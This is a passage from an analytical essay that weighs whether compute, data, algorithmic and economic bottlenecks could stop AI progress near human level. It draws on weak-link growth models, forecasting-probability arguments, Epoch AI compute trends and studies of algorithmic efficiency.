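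The table also assumes that labour and compute are equally scarce today. A commenter on the blog post objected by imagining a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee of an AI company. Anyone applying the same formula there would conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about fourfold, yet real AI companies already work far more than four times faster than that one person. The greatest speed-up the formula allows depends heavily on the starting point. At ρ = −0.5, it is 4 times if the two inputs start out balanced, 121 times if labour starts at a hundredth of the balanced amount, and only 1.2 times if labour starts at a hundred times the balanced amount.

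All these figures limit how fast AI improves, not how capable it can become. At a cap of 32, one year could bring as much progress as 32 years at today's pace, and the next year could bring as much again. Progress might slow later because ideas become harder to find, but not because of the cap. Even at a cap of 2, AI could take half as long to reach every level it would have reached anyway.

### Weak links

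The economist Charles Jones has made the most developed case that a few scarce inputs, which he calls "weak links", can hold back growth even when others become almost free. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates it with a car that can't go 300 miles an hour because only some of its parts could withstand that speed. The post also quotes Jones's historical evidence that average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it has for 150 years, even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

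*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to a model of the whole economy. In the model, production consists of many tasks. Machines can completely replace people within a task, but one task cannot easily replace another. Automation therefore moves the constraint to the tasks that people still do. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

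The model gives a formula for what happens when one group of tasks becomes infinitely productive and everything else stays the same:

gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the group's share of costs, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. σ measures the same thing as ρ on another scale, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The formula reduces to Amdahl's law when σ is ½, and it gives the caps in the table above when s is ½.

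Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. With σ at ½, making software infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti then supposed that AI automated all cognitive work, which they took to be a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by less than a fifth. But the result is sensitive to σ. Output would rise by half if σ were ½ and would more than triple if σ were ¾.

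Jones and Tonetti also tested the idea against history. They estimated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use went on improving as they did, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.) On this estimate, growth came mostly from strengthening one weak link after another. The estimate is uncertain, however. They used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, they label the draft preliminary, and the 87 per cent falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1.

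The argument is strongest if people must always do some of the tasks. Suppose 5 per cent of tasks can never be automated. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 per cent would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Long-run growth in output per person would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. That 5 per cent would be enough to prevent an explosion, much as Hartmann's premise 2 claims, although growth of 0.5 per cent a year is still exponential.

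The same model predicts explosive growth if machines can eventually do every task. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, economic growth exceeds 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. In a scenario based on the past record of American business as a whole, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above their old trend. For about 75 years, nobody in that economy could tell from the growth figures whether some tasks would never be automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones that automation will come earlier than he assumes, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

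Weak links are good evidence that fast progress in one area need not bring fast growth in the whole economy, but much weaker evidence about how capable AI can become. Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly. His argument applies to an intelligence explosion only if AI research contains tasks that AI cannot do or speed up.

Slower economic growth would not necessarily make AI safer either, although Hartmann thought that limits on AI reduce the risk. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, pointed out that weak links may delay AI's benefits and bring its dangers forward. Production depends on every link, so an attacker needs to break only one. A criminal could use an AI that excels only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

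The blog post on compute bottlenecks also describes the opposite of a weak-link process. There may be several routes to superintelligence, and only one has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better software around existing models, or use AI to produce training data. Output then depends on the best route instead of the worst, so a constraint on any single route does little harm.

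It therefore matters whether the items on a list of constraints are all required or can substitute for one another. Hartmann's list contains some of each. He treats better algorithms as a way around slow chips, which makes compute and algorithms partial substitutes. Physical tests of new hypotheses seem more like a requirement, because reasoning cannot fully replace a measurement that nobody has made.

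### No constraint ever, or none before a given level

Hartmann is right that a forecast of endless exponential growth assumes that no constraint will ever stop it. But someone who predicts that AI capability will grow exponentially until it reaches some level X has to assume only that no constraint will stop it before X.

Hartmann's own example shows the difference. If one bacterium multiplies until a billion cells fill the dish, the population doubles about 30 times before the wall of the dish stops it. An observer can't tell from the existence of a wall whether the population will ever reach a million.

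The strength of a forecast depends on X. If X is ten times today's capability, the sceptic has to identify a constraint that binds soon, whereas physical limits already make the sceptic right if X is beyond anything physics allows. Chalmers's argument falls in between, since he needed growth to last only until AI was perhaps a hundred times as intelligent as a human.

This also weakens Hartmann's point that the decisive constraint might not be on his list. An unidentified constraint may well exist, but nobody can say at what level it binds, so it can't support the claim that growth will stop near the human level.

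### What counting limits adds

A longer list of possible limits can still make it more likely that at least one stops growth before AI reaches some level X. Suppose there are five limits, each with a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If they are independent, the chance that none does is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 83 per cent. If they are fully correlated, either all of them stop growth or none does, and the chance is only 30 per cent.

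The five limits on Hartmann's list are not independent. A collapse in investment would slow work on chips, data collection and experiments together. A method that learned as efficiently as a child would ease the shortages of both data and compute. Common causes like these bring the combined chance below 83 per cent. Other links raise it, because developers who overcome one limit may reach another sooner. For instance, buying more compute to train larger models uses up the available text faster.

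Substitution also lowers the chance that growth stops. Suppose that compute and algorithms can fully replace each other, so that this pair stops growth only if both run out. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of running out, the chance that both do is 9 per cent. With the other three limits included, the chance that growth stops falls from 83 to 69 per cent. Hartmann's word "one" no longer applies to compute and algorithms, since neither can stop growth alone.

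*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that listing many events, any one of which would be enough to cause an outcome, can make that outcome look too likely. If ten independent limits each have a 30 per cent chance of stopping growth, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. Someone who wants to make growth look unlikely to continue can keep adding limits, and each will seem reasonable because 30 per cent sounds moderate.

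The opposite error is to list many stages that must all succeed, which makes an outcome look too unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which comes to about 2 per cent overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74 per cent.

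Yudkowsky identified three mistakes behind such forecasts:

- Forecasters multiply the wrong probabilities. The chance of passing a later stage should assume that all the earlier ones went well, and people rarely change their view of the world enough when they merely imagine this. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he first looked.
- They overlook alternative routes. If there is another way to reach the outcome, a listed stage may not be necessary.
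- They avoid extreme probabilities. Many stages may really have a 95 per cent chance of success, but people hesitate to say so, and a long list of cautious estimates can bring the total close to zero.

The same mistakes can affect a list of limits on AI. "At least one of five limits will bind" and "AI must get past all five" describe the same situation, with probabilities of 83 and 17 per cent in the example. But getting past the first limit might show that money and engineering effort overcome such limits more easily than people thought. If the chances of getting past the five limits in turn were then 70, 80, 85, 90 and 90 per cent, the chance of getting past all of them would be 39 per cent, more than twice the original 17 per cent, although the chance for the first limit has not changed.

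Some critics of Yudkowsky's essay thought the word "fallacy" went too far. Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is valid as long as each probability takes the earlier stages into account. One commenter complained that the name blurs the difference between breaking a forecast into stages and doing so badly. Another quoted a former participant in a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters used the method all the time. A third worried more about people who trust simple models too much than about people who are too cautious.

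The critics also objected to Yudkowsky's other example, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Yudkowsky called it an egregious case but did not show in detail what was wrong with it. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and one commenter thought the response cleared him of the charge. Another defended Yudkowsky's point about conditional probabilities, arguing that if cryonics companies kept people frozen for as long as necessary, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make the later stages more likely to succeed too.

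The critics are right about the mathematics, and Yudkowsky's warnings are still useful for checking a particular list. Hartmann gave no probabilities, so he could not have made the mistake of multiplying the wrong ones. But his argument depends on whether his limits are separate and essential, and whether they bind early enough.

### When one limit gives way

A single constraint can stop growth, but any other constraints determine how much further growth can go once people overcome it. Suppose compute limits AI to a capability level of 10, data limits it to 12 and algorithms limit it to 1,000, and none can replace another. AI then stops at 10. If engineers remove the limit on compute, AI rises only to 12, where data stops it. If data had also allowed a level of 1,000, the same breakthrough would have raised AI's capability a hundredfold.

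A single binding constraint explains why growth has stopped, but how long it stays stopped depends on how hard the constraint is to remove and how far away the next one is. Scarcity makes an input more valuable, which gives companies a reason to find more of it or do without it. Several limits at about the same level are more durable than one, because engineers have to overcome all of them before growth can resume.

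### Ceilings at different heights

Ord divided the possible ceilings on a self-improving AI into six kinds:

- Limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game in which the other side had a large enough advantage, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents.
- Limits of intelligence for a given amount of resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars. If more intelligence required more matter and energy than that, an AI would have to expand to other stars, which would be slow.
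- Limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may do far less computation than physics would allow with the same resources.
- Limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other kind of system running on the same compute.
- Limits of training data. Existing data, and whatever an AI could gather while it improved itself, may leave out much of what some skills require, such as knowledge that people can't put into words.
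- Earlier limits. Self-improvement may stall before it reaches any of the other ceilings because of some weakness in the AI that began the process.

Hartmann's five constraints have counterparts on this list, but Ord's ceilings lie at very different heights. If progress in silicon chips ended, AI could still advance on another kind of hardware, but no technology could take it past the limits of intelligence itself. Ord warned against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue to that highest ceiling and produce something close to an all-knowing, perfectly rational agent. It might stop much lower, and different explosions could stop at different levels. Ord's list gives no estimate of where any of the ceilings lies relative to humans, so it supports Hartmann's expectation of a ceiling but not his claim that the ceiling is near.

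Ord also described two ways growth could level off. An AI could run out of room for improvement as it approached the best possible design, or its growing size and complexity could become a burden, and progress might then stop well short of that design. In simple economic models, diminishing returns slow growth but never halt it, which Ord attributed to the equation that economists chose. With a more flexible equation, returns can fall to zero and put a ceiling on growth.

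Other limits apply to the speed of growth. If capability can rise by no more than a fixed amount each year, its path approaches a straight line, while a fixed percentage limit makes it approach an exponential curve. Ord thought a likely cause of such a limit was a minimum generation time, because each turn of the self-improvement loop probably takes some time that no one can eliminate. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expected their gains to run out quickly unless the slower loops also continued.

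From this he derived a possible course for an intelligence explosion. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of their work, each turn of the loop gets shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before if each turn still improves capability by the same percentage. Much later, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

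In that sequence, the limit on generation time makes growth exponential again. Without it, growth could have kept accelerating. Exponential growth can therefore result from a constraint, so it does not require the absence of all constraints, contrary to Hartmann's premise 2.

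## Compute, from chips and power to experiments

Hartmann listed compute as the first constraint and cited the slowing of Moore's law as evidence. How strongly compute constrains growth depends on how long developers can keep adding it and whether AI research could continue without more.

### Growth without Moore's law

Moore's law concerns only single chips. The compute that goes into an AI model also depends on how many chips the developer uses, how well their design suits the work and how long training lasts.

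At its traditional pace of one doubling every two years, Moore's law multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by 32 in a decade. At the slower pace that Intel's chief executive described in 2015, the figure is 16. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, a pace that would multiply it by about 10,000 in a decade. Each year these systems had 1.6 times as many chips as the year before, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 the company xAI had one with 200,000.

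The chips improved faster than Moore's law partly because designers specialised them for neural networks. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and low-precision numbers are usually good enough. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit numbers. Training runs have also become about 20 per cent longer each year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

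Hartmann's evidence therefore concerned only one source of growth in compute, and not the largest. But the other sources also require resources. For example, a company that doubles its compute by buying twice as many of the same chips needs about twice the money and electricity.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In its August 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow by then: power supply, chip supply, data supply and latency. Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. Data has to pass through the layers of a network in order, so a step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work.

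The table compares these estimates with the compute used to train GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power, spread over several regions | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained on 16,000 H100 chips using 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United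 States were then using about 20 gigawatts on average. Epoch AI's best guess was that the company with the most resources could put together about 8 gigawatts for one run by linking data centres in different regions.

A training run needs all these inputs, so the tightest limit determines its maximum size, as in Liebig's law. Epoch AI concluded that a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be possible by 2030, a step similar to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected power to run short first and chips second. The bottlenecks in making chips were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a processor, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data.

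The ranges overlap so much that the order of the constraints could easily be different. For example, data at the low end of its range would stop growth before power would at its central estimate. All the figures also apply to a particular year. Epoch AI thought a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity within three to five years, so power limited the speed of growth but didn't set a permanent ceiling.

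### What has happened since

In 2024 Epoch AI thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts would probably be possible by 2030. The first site reached 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which the AI company Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. Colossus 2, a site owned by SpaceX's AI business, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

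The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, the record would reach 5 gigawatts before the end of 2028. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, rising from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, Epoch AI reported in June 2026. Construction time is one limit on this growth. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* took, or are planned to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of building to reach 1 gigawatt.

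Worldwide growth has been slower. In January 2026 all the AI chips in the world were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Some signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might only have reflected a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

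If training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year while the supply of compute grows more slowly, each run has to take a larger share of the supply. There is some room for this now, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would increase their compute at most fivefold. They also need compute to serve their customers, whose demand appeared in May 2026 to be growing much faster than supply. More efficient use has made up part of the difference. In one year the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, while its computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

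Money is another limit. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 per cent of the country's economic output in early 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the boom. Four more doublings would take it above 22 per cent, so the share cannot keep doubling for long. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. Two months later, after a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

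Local opposition has also slowed construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that this opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

None of these limits had ended exponential growth by late 2026. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, again concluded that the main trends could continue until 2030. According to the study, the most credible causes of a change were investors losing confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could instead speed up growth.

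But the fourfold trend cannot last much beyond 2030. Suppose that a training run in 2030 needs 6 gigawatts, that chips keep becoming 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, as they did between 2010 and 2024, and that training runs don't get longer. Fourfold growth in compute each year would then require power to triple every year. Less than five years later, one training run would need 1,200 gigawatts, the combined capacity of every power station in the United States today.

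The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts an earlier change. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. If compute now quadruples every year, it would then quadruple every three or four years. That is still exponential growth, but with a doubling time of about two years instead of six months.

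### The physical limits of computing

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, chips could become about 240,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit. This would take about 50 years if efficiency improved 1.28-fold a year. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient. Ordinary silicon chips will probably stop improving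 long before they reach the limit, because transistors leak current and the wires between them take energy to charge.

Physical limits give little support to Hartmann's claim that AI will level off near the human level. By his own figure, the human brain runs on about 12 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at that power. If engineers could match the brain's efficiency, the power New Carlisle uses would be enough for more than 80 million brains. Nobody knows how to build such hardware, but no law of physics rules it out.

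### Experiments as a bottleneck

Slower growth in compute would matter less if AI could improve its own algorithms on the chips that already exist. The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments. Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without training a model. Millions of AIs doing research might design better experiments and waste fewer, but once they had got the most out of each one, the amount of compute would limit their pace. As the easy discoveries ran out, each new one would take more experiments, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

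Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. AI systems that do research also need compute. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the number of chips is fixed, chips that run these systems are not available for experiments.

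Researchers at Epoch AI tried to estimate the strength of this bottleneck from other industries. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, so plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. If labour and compute combined in the same way in AI research, no number of AI researchers could make progress more than about six times faster.

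Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that such estimates are a poor guide to AI. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase the amount of labour by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise to make better use of whatever they have plenty of, and the bottleneck looks weaker. Davidson thought fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

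Another problem is that the estimates measure what happens when a business hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as its best people instead of its typical ones. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the quality of researchers matters a great deal.

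Davidson also argued that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so this input can grow even if the number of chips does not. A sceptic could reply that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson answered that researchers might learn enough from smaller experiments. He added that the world could run fewer experiments of that size than ten years earlier, because the biggest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress in algorithms had not slowed.

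The history of AI research covers a much wider range than the manufacturing data. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, or about 17 million-fold between 2012 and 2024. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Even if staff had tripled every year since 2012, and research compute had grown only as fast as training compute, compute per worker would have risen about 30-fold. But an intelligence explosion would lower compute per worker. The history shows that research can absorb much more compute per worker, but it provides little evidence about whether research could make good use of far more workers per chip.

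Davidson defined an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year, without any extra hardware. His best guess was that the compute bottleneck would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well slow the later ones. He very tentatively put the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 per cent.

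### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution using data on AI companies themselves. They had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will shift strongly towards compute. If it needs both in fixed proportions, its mix will hardly change. In the basic version of their model:

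ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which compute per worker rises when wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case fixed compute caps the speed of research.

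The basic version gave an elasticity of 2.58. This would mean that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of compute, and that the speed of research would have no cap.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version in which the research input is the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

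The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while the largest training runs became bigger. If the price of compute halves but the largest run uses four times as much, a full-scale experiment costs twice as much. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and if companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, they probably could not do without it.

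Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. Other estimates of the ratio are higher. The estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its R&D compute for experiments implies nine times as much for experiments as for final training, and Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* describes a roughly equal split of AI's power between training, experiments and inference. An error in the ratio would affect Whitfill and Wu's results only if the true ratio had changed over time. The second version is more sensitive to such a change, because a constant ratio means that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged that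 this estimate could be badly wrong.

The basic version has better data but is also fragile. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered its elasticity of substitution from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes. Accounting for the size of the largest training runs also changed the result a lot, which should not have happened if the basic version described research correctly.

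Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They suggested that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. As a cheaper alternative, they proposed asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Improvements that need scale

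Fixed compute could slow algorithmic progress in another way if the best improvements only help large models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

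Researchers began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made small models only 7.9 times more efficient. That includes the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017. Even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

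Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extended the trend to 2023 compute budgets, the switch to transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between larger models and more data, which also matters more at scale, contributed another factor of 3.7. With the other improvements, the total came to about 3,360, still short of 22,000 but much closer. For someone who had trained only small models, the gain might have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

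These results also make it harder to say how fast algorithms are improving, because what looks like exponential progress in algorithms could be a result of growth in compute. Suppose developers use a design that is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, and train larger models with it every year. The efficiency of their models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer does not grow at all.

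This weakens Davidson's argument from history. Even as full-scale experiments became scarcer, progress in algorithms may have looked steady because training runs kept growing and older discoveries became more valuable. It also casts doubt on his hope that researchers could rely on small experiments, since a method that works well only at scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Most of the effect comes from two changes, which is a small sample for predicting future ones. The study also leaves out everything since 2023, including reasoning systems.

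Cunningham and colleagues used an extreme case to show what dependence on scale could mean for self-improvement:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but further improvements to the algorithms do nothing until compute grows. At that point, even an AI that found better algorithms would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

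They also offered the reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at scale because they expected more compute every year and so had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, developers or their AI systems could look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories with few chips already do. Nobody has tested this at a leading AI company, because compute grew throughout the period these studies cover.

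## Algorithms and the returns to AI research

Hartmann accepted that better algorithms could make up for slow chips for a while, but he expected the gains to shrink soon. Whether they will depends on how far today's algorithms are from the best possible ones, and on how much extra research each gain takes. AI may do much of that research, but some limits on speed would remain even if it did all of it.

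### The limit on sorting

Hartmann's precedent was sorting, where the big improvement came early. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping any pair in the wrong order. For n items it needs up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 500 billion for a million items. Quicksort picks one item, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and repeats this on each part. On average it sorts a million items with about 25 million comparisons.

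No method that compares pairs of items can do much better than quicksort. A list of n items can be in any of n! orders (n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm has to identify which. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. An algorithm that handles every order therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For a million items, that is about 1.85 × 10⁷, or about 27,000 times fewer than bubble sort needs. Quicksort had already achieved a 20,000-fold gain, so later methods could save at most another quarter of the comparisons. Beyond that, programmers could only make each step faster or exploit lists that are already partly in order, as Timsort does.

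Even this limit applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing items. Radix sort groups numbers by their digits instead, so the minimum number of comparisons doesn't constrain it.

The sorting analogy can't show that the gains in AI are nearly over, because nobody has proved that a comparable limit lies near today's learning algorithms. Hartmann's remark that a billion parameters cannot be trained with one subtraction does point to a minimum of at least a billion operations, one to set each parameter. But training uses about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepMind's 2022 results suggest about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a billion-parameter model then takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, 120 billion times as many. The true minimum must be far above a billion operations, but nobody knows how far.

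### Room for improvement in learning

The record so far is one of steady gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown:

| What researchers measured | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
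| Training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019 | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Only those training improvements that help small and large models equally | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold |

Two estimates for all stages of development combined are 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Each estimate is also highly uncertain. For the science questions, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The lowest figure in the table excludes improvements that work best at scale, which account for most of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

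These rates, even if steady, are weak evidence about a ceiling. The human brain offers some evidence about where that ceiling is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that language models learn "very roughly" 100,000 times less efficiently than people. It compares an estimate that a brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood with a hypothetical future model trained with 10²⁹ operations. If that model were as capable as a human, it would have used 100,000 times as much computation.

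The result depends on how many operations a model needs to match people. If it needed 10²⁷, the gap would be only 1,000-fold. With efficiency tripling every year, developers would close that gap in a little over six years, and a 100,000-fold gap in ten and a half.

Hartmann's reply that evolution pre-trained the brain applies here too. A newborn's brain doesn't start with random connections, so the figure of 10²⁴ operations leaves out whatever evolution contributed. This makes the brain weaker evidence that an AI could learn so efficiently from scratch. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to record the strength of every connection, so it must encode general plans for wiring and learning instead. Developers would also have to find an equally good starting point only once, because they can copy it into every later model.

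MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the ceiling to lie well above the brain's efficiency. Brains can't use the same connection strengths in many places at once, as some artificial networks do, and they can't connect directly to computer tools. If the best balance between model size and data is the same for brains as for AI, a human brain would also learn most efficiently from about 10,000 times as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime. The last argument is speculative because nobody has shown that the same balance applies to brains.

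Progress might stop well before any such ceiling. A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings. If progress were equally likely to stop at any point along the way, it would stop after about eight doublings on average, a gain of roughly 300-fold.

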